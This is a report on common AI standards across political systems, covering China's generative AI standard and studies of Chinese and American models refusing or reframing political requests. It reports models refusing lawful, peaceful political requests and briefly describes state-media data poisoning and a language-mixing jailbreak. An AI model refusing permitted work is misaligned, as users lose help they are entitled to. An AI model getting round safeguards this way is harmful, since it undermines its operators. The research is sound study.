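# Common standards for AI across democratic and authoritarian states

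## What it means for AI to have values and for a standard to be common

A common standard for artificial intelligence (AI) applies the same requirement to AI systems, or to the organisations that make them, whatever a country's political system. States with very different governments already share standards for aircraft and telephone networks. AI is harder to standardise because a chatbot answers questions about history, religion and government, and its answers favour some people and principles over others. Which ones they favour depends on the chatbot's training text, its developer's choices and government demands, all of which vary between countries.

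The variation matters more because countries also use AI systems built elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report on Chinese AI that businesses across the American economy already use open-weight models from China, and that much of this use is hard to track. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Bresnick (2026) pointed out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American computing infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread.

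A claim about an AI system's values is a claim about its behaviour. Its value orientation is the pattern of what it endorses, refuses, omits or favours when people or principles conflict. The term applies whether or not the system believes anything.

### Where values enter a model

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, sort the ways to control such a system into training data, further training, and controls that operate while people use it. The last group covers both the operator's written instructions and separate filtering programs, which work differently enough to discuss individually.

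The question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" can show what happens at each point. That spring, students and workers occupied the square in Beijing. The government banned the demonstrations under martial law. On the night of 3 June it sent in the army, which killed at least several hundred people. Chinese censors have suppressed the subject since.

Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. If the Chinese-language part of that text holds few accounts of the killings and many official ones, the model becomes more likely to give the official version when asked in Chinese. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of a public training collection with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese state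 and with items from a party study app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long runs of words with that material. The share was almost 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who only blocked such sites would miss most of them.

To see whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model from the American company Meta, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 articles it answered that China is a democratic country. Training on the same amount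 of ordinary Chinese web text did not change the original answer, though it also made the model somewhat more favourable overall. The size of the effect in commercial systems is uncertain, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text and companies do not disclose their own mix of data. But models are still trained on state media. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later found that current models complete memorised phrases from it at substantially higher rates than the older ones did. The exposure is greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the share of state media in Uyghur web data at up to 17.8%.

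The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on selected examples or feedback to shape how the model behaves. Developers may collect human ratings of competing answers, or write down principles and train the model to follow them. A developer could mark a refusal as the right response to the Tiananmen question, or reward an answer that mentions only the restoration of order. The literature calls the first response refusal and the second, which follows an official account, reframing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) explains that fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable safety layer over a neutral core, as many people picture it.

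Models trained to censor a topic usually still have the knowledge. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined the internal activity of four models when they were asked about Tiananmen in Chinese. A simple classifier could pick out politically sensitive questions perfectly in all four, but this is weak evidence because it can separate questions about food from questions about technology just as well. Stronger evidence came from deleting the internal signal that tracks political sensitivity. Most of the models then gave accurate accounts, though one produced the wrong historical events. Fine-tuning had mainly taught these models how to respond when they recognised the topic. Someone who has the weights can therefore retrain them to respond differently. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship and published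 the result as *R1 1776*.

Whoever runs the finished model as a product can also place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation. Users normally do not see them. Adding one sentence ("describe events in modern Chinese history as official documents describe them") would change the Tiananmen answer within minutes, without changing the weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Ball and Hackemann count the episode as deliberate realignment towards the owner's politics. Under either account, the change did not require retraining the model.

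Filters are separate programs that check the user's question before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user does. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots for one week in March 2025, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and recorded the traffic between server and browser. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked the Tiananmen question in Chinese before any answer began. Other blocks came after an answer had begun. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent the browser a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning, so the product's value orientation differed from the model's.

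The five companies work under the same Chinese content rules, but those rules allow very different products. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, while Doubao blocked 14. These figures leave out refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao may have relied more on fine-tuning.

American companies filter as well. The web version of ChatGPT appears to pass both questions and answers through a separate moderation program, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes a layer that Microsoft seems to have added to its Copilot chatbot in May 2024 to block questions about elections. Ball and Hackemann conclude that the technique that withholds bomb-making instructions will work equally well for withholding information about a massacre. A standard that required only reliable filtering would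 make both kinds of filtering more effective.

The stages also differ in how hard they are to change and to inspect. Changing the training data takes enormous resources and alters what the model can say at all, whereas a system prompt takes almost no effort to write or withdraw. An inspector who downloads the weights and tests them will miss the prompt and the filters, while one who tests the online service sees only the combined effect and cannot easily tell which part produced an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, had this problem. Qwen3 Max returned server errors to sensitive questions, and tests through online services could not fully separate restrictions in the weights from those the host had added.

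### Three senses of "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI

In policy debates, calling an AI system "democratic" or "authoritarian" can refer to its maker's country, the model's behaviour, or how a state uses it.

When companies and governments talk about an AI's values, they often mean the values of its maker's country. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi as part of a programme "rooted in democratic values". The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so the phrase can hardly describe the customer's government.

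Researchers can measure a model's behaviour. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) used a psychological questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, ratings of world leaders and requests to name role models. The models generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the questions were in Mandarin. The label a model receives can therefore depend on the language in which it is tested.

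State use concerns what a government does to people with AI. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) argues that the usual idea of AI safety covers dangers such as chatbots that encourage crime or self-harm but leaves out protection from governments. Nicholas Wright, a scholar affiliated with Georgetown University, warns that without deliberate rules, democracies too could slide into government by surveillance.

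An AI system often has a value in one of these senses but not in another. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud service began offering Chinese models from the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, GLM and MiniMax families in February 2026. Chinese developers trained the weights of these models, but an American firm decides about filters on the servers that run them. If a customer asks one of the models about Tiananmen, the blocks that Ablove and colleagues found in the Chinese apps may not apply, but whatever the developers trained into the weights still does.

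The separation is reversed in Abu Dhabi. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI is fine-tuning a ChatGPT for the Emirati government, and that according to one person who worked on it, the Emirates hope it will follow the monarchy's political line. On the same day, OpenAI published its rules for country versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It allows changes to language and tone but not to "the substance or balance of facts presented", and promises to tell users when the law has forced an omission. But OpenAI lists these promises under products it offers directly to consumers, and it is not obvious that they cover a version built for a government. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, asks how anyone will protect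 human rights against government demands in such partnerships. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told Computer Weekly that Chinese AI would stay in the Emirates' public surveillance systems for some time, so the same state could use an American chatbot and Chinese surveillance.

Democracies make and buy surveillance tools too. Police in South Wales used live facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, including at a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held this use unlawful, mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Neither a label based on the software's maker nor a test of the software's opinions would have revealed that problem.

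### Rules about values and rules about capabilities

Values-based regulation specifies which values AI must respect or express. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve. The list includes democracy, freedom and the rule of law, as well as patriotism and harmony. States can therefore agree on the word "democracy" but mean different things by it. The word was similarly ambiguous when the retrained Llama model called China democratic. Democratic states also write values-based rules, usually in the language of human rights.

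Capability-based regulation applies to a system because of what it can do, or a proxy for that, regardless of its values. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The model's answers to questions about Tiananmen don't affect whether it exceeds the threshold. The Act also protects fundamental rights, so a single law can contain both capability-based and value-based rules. People still disagree about whether compute is a good proxy for capability, and whether deciding which capabilities are dangerous is itself a value judgement.

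### Common to whom, about what, and checked by whom

People who call for common standards may be asking for any of four things. The first is a principle, which is a statement of aims, such as the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. A principle commits governments politically, and each can interpret it at home. The second is a treaty duty, which legally binds the states that ratify the treaty. One such treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024.

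Technical standards are detailed specifications that experts draft and companies adopt, often because customers or regulators ask for them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard, which specifies how an organisation should manage its AI but not what the AI should do. A company could meet it and still block every question about 1989, provided it documented and reviewed the decision. A test threshold is a measured result that triggers a duty. For example, states might agree to ban the release of any model that raises a novice's success at making a pathogen above a set level. The European compute threshold works similarly, but it measures the computation used in training rather than a test result.

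A standard may be common to states, because their governments have agreed to it, or only to companies. A Chinese developer that sells in Europe must obey European law there, even if the Chinese government has not agreed to that law. A standard may cover a model's answers, its developer's procedures or its dangerous abilities, and states that disagree about the answers may still share an interest in regulating the abilities. Compliance might be verified by the developer, its own government, an importing country or an outside body with access to weights, prompts and filters. Suppose two governments promise that AI will give truthful information, and each certifies its own chatbots. Both could report full compliance even if one country's services blocked questions about Tiananmen before they reached the model.

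## China's national standard for generative AI

China checks chatbots against political values before the public may use them. The legal basis is the Interim Measures, a set of rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The first item of Article 4, as translated in ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, is "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". Engineers cannot test a model against that phrase, but a later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives them a list of unacceptable content, sample sizes and pass marks.

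### Article 4 and the filing system

The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required more than the final rules do, because generated content itself had to "embody" the core socialist values, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). Read literally, this applied even to content unrelated to politics. The final Article 4 requires providers and users of the services to uphold the values, and lists content that they must not generate, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. A service can comply by leaving that content out. Four further items cover discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, the rights of other people, and accuracy and transparency.

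The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore study an uncensored model internally without breaching the Measures.

Providers must file a public service with the CAC if it has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". The category comes from earlier rules for services such as forums and live video, where people can spread a message or organise. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 796 filed services by 28 February 2026. Another 481 applications had gone through registration, a local procedure for products that call an already filed model. The register is growing quickly, with 446 of the 748 services filed by the end of 2025 completing the process that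 year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

Foreign companies also file their AI services. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly AI bulletin of the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree, lists Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI among seven on-phone services whose filing the CAC announced in July 2026. American, South Korean and Chinese companies therefore meet the same requirement in the Chinese market, although the American and South Korean governments have not agreed to it.

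Filing includes a political examination, which the Financial Times described in 2024. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises that reporting, officials questioned the models, often about sensitive politics and President Xi Jinping, and examined how companies had trained and safeguarded them. An employee of a Hangzhou developer said its model failed the first round for reasons the company couldn't identify, then passed after months of "guessing and adjusting", as Davies recounted in *Communist AI?*. A company that doesn't know which answers failed has a reason to censor more than officials want. Officials limited this by allowing a model to refuse to answer no more than 5% of the questions.

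Foreign models score badly on such criteria unless someone adapts them. The Decoder also reported that a laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%. The gap is a poor measure of how dangerous either model was, because "safety" here included political conformity.

### The 31 risks

China's market regulator and its standards administration issued GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a full English translation. The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, and from a draft of May 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so several companies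 helped write requirements for their own services. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

According to its introduction, the standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and one of its purposes is to support filing. Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five items of Article 4.

| Group | Risks | Content |
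|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to social stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else that Chinese law prohibits |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
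| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| A.5 Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in fields such as medicine, counselling and finance |

In the first group, the standard makes a political value measurable by testing whether an answer contains any of eight kinds of forbidden content. A person or a classifier can mark each answer as containing such content or not, and the developer can count the marked answers. No test in the standard checks whether an answer expresses democracy, harmony or any other value on the official list.

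Democracies regulate most of the subjects in the other four groups, which contain 23 of the 31 risks. The privacy rules are similar. A Chinese developer needs a person's consent before training on their personal information, unless the law provides another basis. European data protection law also requires a legal basis, even for text that is publicly available online. Merits & Tree describe draft European guidelines from July 2026 that apply this principle to web scraping for generative AI. Training data has also led to copyright disputes in the United States and Europe, where copyright owners have sued AI companies.

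Democratic laws and the Chinese standard both address discrimination, but democratic laws mainly forbid discriminatory treatment, for example by an employer or a landlord, while the Chinese standard covers discriminatory text. An insulting joke about people from one province would fail under A.2 of the standard, but it would usually be lawful speech in the United States.

Many democracies also restrict some items in the political group, such as terrorist propaganda and some kinds of pornography. Germany punishes incitement to ethnic hatred, while American law protects much of it. Democracies prohibit particular forms of false information, such as fraud and defamation, but a general ban would give the government power to decide what is true.

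The remaining items have no close democratic equivalent. Democracies punish incitement to violence against the state, but they let people argue peacefully for a different system of government, embarrass their country or campaign for part of it to leave. A British chatbot can legally set out the case for Scottish independence, while a Chinese chatbot that did the same for Tibet could fail under the item on separatism. An accurate account of the killings in Beijing in 1989 could fail under the item on harm to the national image. The last of the eight items in the political group covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so the group extends beyond the topics it names.

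Authoritarian states do not agree on one list either. Russia's lower house passed a bill in July 2026 that requires officially recognised "sovereign" and "national" foundation models to conform to traditional Russian morality, according to Merits & Tree. A model that upholds core socialist values would not automatically meet that requirement.

### Limits on training data

Clause 4 of the standard requires developers to examine a random sample of a source before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or unhealthy information, which mainly means content from groups A.1 to A.4, the developer may not collect from that source. The same limit applies to a second check after collection.

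The limit applies to whole sources. If a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign newspaper's website and marks 60 of them (6%) as harmful to China's national image, the developer must exclude the entire site, including unrelated pages such as football reports. A state newspaper would pass easily. The rule can therefore shift the training data towards the scripted articles that changed Llama 2's answers in the experiment by Waight and colleagues.

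A source may be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, so the newspaper's pages could still arrive inside a huge open dataset whose overall share of forbidden content is below 5%. The developer must then filter everything it has collected, using keywords, classifiers or manual checks. Appendix B calls for a manual check of at least 4,000 items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and 96% of them must be acceptable. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data and has a pass mark of 98%.

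If a developer uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The standard does not specify a ratio, although it sets numbers for most of its other political judgements.

Clause 4 also requires people who label examples for fine-tuning to be trained and pass an assessment, and nobody may review their own work. The standard separates task labels, which teach a model to do tasks, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid the 31 risks. The developer checks samples from each batch of task labels, but a reviewer must approve every safety label individually.

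### How the tests of answers work

Clause 5 requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. To measure this, the developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each political or discrimination risk and 20 or more for each of the others. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random, has people judge the answers, and runs a separate check with keywords and classifiers. Both results must reach 90%.

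For a model to comply, no more than 100 of 1,000 sampled answers can fail. Because the test uses a sample, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would pass only about half the time, so a careful developer would aim for a rate nearer 8%.

The 90% minimum applies to the average over all the risks, so it cannot by itself guarantee control of any particular political subject. If a bank of the minimum size has the minimum 50 questions on separatism, a random draw of 1,000 contains about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still meet the 90% minimum with 75 more failures on other questions.

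The test also applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, the model's direct output before any other processing. A filter that hides bad answers therefore does not help a model pass, and the developer has to build much of the required behaviour into the weights through data selection and fine-tuning. Behaviour trained into the weights remains when a foreign host such as Amazon runs the model.

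Filters still matter after a model passes the test. A model that only just meets the 90% minimum could give 100,000 unacceptable answers to a million questions like those in the bank. If filters caught 95% of these, users would still see 5,000. Clause 6 requires developers to screen what users type, employ people to monitor the service, and set a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Appendix B requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. The library has to cover only the political and discrimination groups, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Some companies also replace answers while users are reading them, and The Decoder described ByteDance as a leader in this technique.

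A model could pass the 90% test by refusing every question, because a refusal contains no forbidden content. The standard prevents this by also requiring models to answer questions. They must refuse those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy information, but "all other questions shall be answered".

To test this, the developer writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The second contains questions it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups, national image and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The developer then tests the model on at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 285 from the first bank and no more than 15 from the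 second.

Together, these requirements favour reframing, because a model that must discuss China's political system without harming the national image is safest giving an official account. But the developer decides which question bank a question goes into, and officials in the 2024 tests expected models to avoid the Tiananmen killings altogether. The duty to answer therefore still allows the outright blocks that Ablove and colleagues recorded.

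### Frontier risks and enforcement

TC260-003 had also asked developers to pay attention to long-term risks from the most advanced models, such as their ability to deceive humans, copy or modify themselves, write malware and create biological or chemical weapons. As Bit Wise explained in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the document gave no details of how to do this, and the draft of May 2024 removed the passage. The final standard's list of 31 risks does not restore it. An answer containing instructions for a weapon would still fail as prohibited content. But the tests count bad answers to a fixed bank of questions and do not measure the most harmful thing a model could help someone do. Chinese institutions have addressed frontier risks in separate frameworks.

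The draft also dropped a clause from TC260-003 that required a service built on another company's model to use one on file with the authorities. Some readers had interpreted the clause as a ban on foreign models such as Llama, while some Chinese lawyers thought enough fine-tuning would satisfy it. The final standard recommends that a service disclose which foundation model it uses, but its test procedure treats disclosure as optional.

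It is uncertain how strictly these requirements are enforced. A GB/T standard is recommended and not legally binding in itself. Developers run the tests themselves or choose an agency, and Bit Wise cited industry insiders who said that essentially nobody used an agency. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that a developer could train on forbidden data and conceal it. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce. CSET doubts that the stricter measures in the final version are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

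Enforcement of the political requirements looks firmer. Developers have to submit their keyword list, labelling rules and test questions when they apply, and officials then run their own tests before release. Bit Wise also cited NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, which advised that provincial offices often want more than the written minimum. NetEase recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions where the draft required 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% where the draft required 95%. NetEase earns money from such advice, but its account fits the months of testing that the Hangzhou employee described to the Financial Times.

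A high score doesn't show that a model will withstand a determined user, because the question banks don't require testers to try to trick it. Peter Gostev, then head of AI at the greetings card company Moonpig, got DeepSeek's public chatbot to discuss Tiananmen by mixing languages and swapping words.

The doubts therefore apply most to the parts of the standard that democracies share. Officials can check a model's political answers by asking it questions, but they need the developer's records to check whether it had consent for its data. Alibaba's preferences are consistent with this. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quoted, the company asked for looser control of training data and accepted more restrictions on output.

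### Changes in 2026

The Interim Measures remained in force in 2026, and regulators ran a campaign to enforce them. On 30 April the CAC began a four-month drive against the misuse of AI, which also examined whether large models had registered, how well their safety reviews worked and whether their training data were secure, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists the same three concerns among the targets of the first phase. According to Merits & Tree, by early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products and removed nine open datasets. The figures show that the CAC enforces its filing and data rules, but also that many products had reached the public without complying.

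The campaign then turned to false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors, most of which democracies also regulate. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported the removal of 5.61 million pieces of content in this effort. It also carried the CAC's statement that Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training and output content. The CAC did not explain the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbots became more restrictive on political questions.

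Chinese authorities have drawn up about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, an official of the China Internet Network Information Center said in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) covers a July draft standard for sorting AI applications by security risk. At the end of July, China's planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law.

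China's rules also cover a risk that has little to do with the state's political line. Since 15 July, separate interim measures have applied to chatbots that offer continuing emotional companionship. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them dependent, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency HKCNA. They must also make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and repeat this if the user shows signs of dependence. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders, most strictly for children.

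## Experiments on political refusal in Chinese and American models

China's rules require chatbots to withhold some political content but also to answer most questions. Researchers have sent the same requests to Chinese and American models and compared the responses. The Chinese models usually refuse more, but the gap varies greatly with the kind of request, its language and the country it concerns.

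### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions, each in 100 separate conversations. They chose subjects that Chinese censors had removed from social media, that Human Rights Watch had covered, or whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023 and DeepSeek from 2025. The American ones were two versions of Llama 2 and three GPT models.

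BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The results on accuracy are more mixed. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that *1984* is a novel by George Orwell. DeepSeek failed this test about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, two other Chinese models, failed about 8% of the time, which is within the American range. In one error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

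Restrictions can also affect harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### Requests for help with political activity

A high refusal rate could mean that a model is cautious about everything. To find out what triggers refusals, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used requests that were identical except for the feature being tested. The study covered four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

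In each political request, someone describing themselves as an ordinary citizen asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. One asked for help organising a protest in Zhengzhou and Qingdao about where the government allowed protests. Two other versions changed only the cities and the name of the government, moving the protest to Lisbon and Porto or to two invented towns. The requests also varied in whether the user wanted to organise other people or to research and write alone, and in whether the user supported or opposed the government. With 18 policy topics, this produced 216 requests. Twelve more requests concerned non-political activities, such as a charity book drive.

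The table gives the percentage of the political requests, in English, that each group of models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

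Changing the setting to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The rest of the request stayed the same, so general caution can't explain the increase. The foreign and fictional settings produced results similar to each other, which rules out a reaction to place names in general. Two AI reviewers classified the responses, and human coders closely agreed with them on a sample of 480.

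Organising other people also raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27 points, while opposing the government raised it by 15. Even among users who supported the government, the rate rose from 24% for those who wanted to write alone to 54% for those who wanted to organise others.

The results varied widely between models. Political organising raised refusals by 49 percentage points for Doubao and 42 for Qwen, but only 19 for Kimi, and it made no real difference for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused 90% of the requests set in China and 11% of those set abroad, so it seems to have reacted mainly to the setting. Organising a non-political event also raised refusals by about 8 points. The extra effect of politics is therefore closer to 19 points, though this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only four Chinese models.

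### The resemblance to Chinese internet censorship

Chinese censors of social media also treat organising as more dangerous than criticism. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones were removed. The censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together for collective action. Harsh criticism of the government and its leaders did not make a post more likely to be removed.

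This makes sense for a government that wants to stay in power. Leaders can learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from criticism. Organising is more dangerous to them because people are more willing to protest when they expect others to join. People at a pro-government rally also learn how to gather a crowd, which may be why censors and models restrict such rallies too.

But the models restrict more than this theory predicts. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of the requests from people who opposed the government but wanted only to write alone. To see whether the models had mistaken criticism for organising, the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95% of the critical requests as not involving organising. Doubao often refused even to classify requests about organising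 in China.

The models could therefore make the distinction, but their refusals did not consistently follow it. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers block too much because allowing a forbidden answer is worse for them than refusing a permitted one. Training against other harms could also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

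The experiment also does not show how a chatbot would treat a known dissident, because every user in it was an "ordinary citizen". This leaves out an important part of Chinese censorship. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) studied how social media companies decide which users to report to the government, and found that the decision often depends more on who is posting than on what they post.

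### What American models refuse

American models refused some of the same requests. They refused about 45% of requests about organising in China, and these made up nearly all their refusals. They were also nearly three times as likely to refuse an organiser who opposed the government as one who supported it.

The reason is unclear. An American developer might want its model to avoid helping users do something that could get them arrested. But all the real foreign countries in the experiment were democracies, so it can't show whether the models would have been equally cautious about protests in Russia or Vietnam.

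American models seem more willing to answer questions about Chinese politics than to help people act on the answers. Frank tested 46 models, 38 of which gave usable results, on questions about sensitive events in China and similar questions about events elsewhere. For example, he paired the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the refusal rates for the two sets of questions differed by no more than 10 percentage points. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused the questions about China 74 points more often than the others. Amazon's Nova was an exception among the American models, with a gap of 38 points, which Frank thinks may come from its training data.

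Small tests of this kind can be badly wrong. When Frank used eight pairs of questions, Kimi K2 appeared to refuse the Chinese questions 88 percentage points more often, but with 32 pairs the gap was only 9 points.

American models also refuse many requests that would help someone build or run an authoritarian state. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave models 58 such requests, on subjects including rigging elections, staging coups and persecuting minorities. GPT-5.5 refused 90% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 88%, about the same as Qwen3.8 Max (88%) and more than DeepSeek (79%). GPT-4o refused 60% and Gemini only 21%.

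The Chinese models refused political requests more often on average, and the gap was 18 points larger than for harmful requests unrelated to politics. But this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. A model that refuses to help plan a coup and one that refuses to help organise a petition would both score as restrictive on a simple count of political refusals, but only the second refusal limits a citizen's lawful activity.

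### From refusal to reframing

A model can also restrict information without refusing. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeated their experiment in Chinese. Heavily qualified answers that gave only part of the requested help rose from 2% of political responses in English to about 23% in Chinese. The gap in outright refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 percentage points to 18, but it was 32 points with partial answers included. The effect of organising was close to that in English.

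In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images. Seven were Chinese, and the other two were Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The main set of 200 images covered subjects such as the 1989 protests, Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In most trials the models described an image, while in others they received only the name of its subject. The researchers used Chinese and English and ran every test three times, collecting 21,708 responses.

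The researchers labelled refusal and reframing separately, counting an answer as reframed if it favoured the Chinese government's account over the documented facts. For example, some models described tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade, a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre, or the flag of the Republic of China as "a flag of Taiwan Province".

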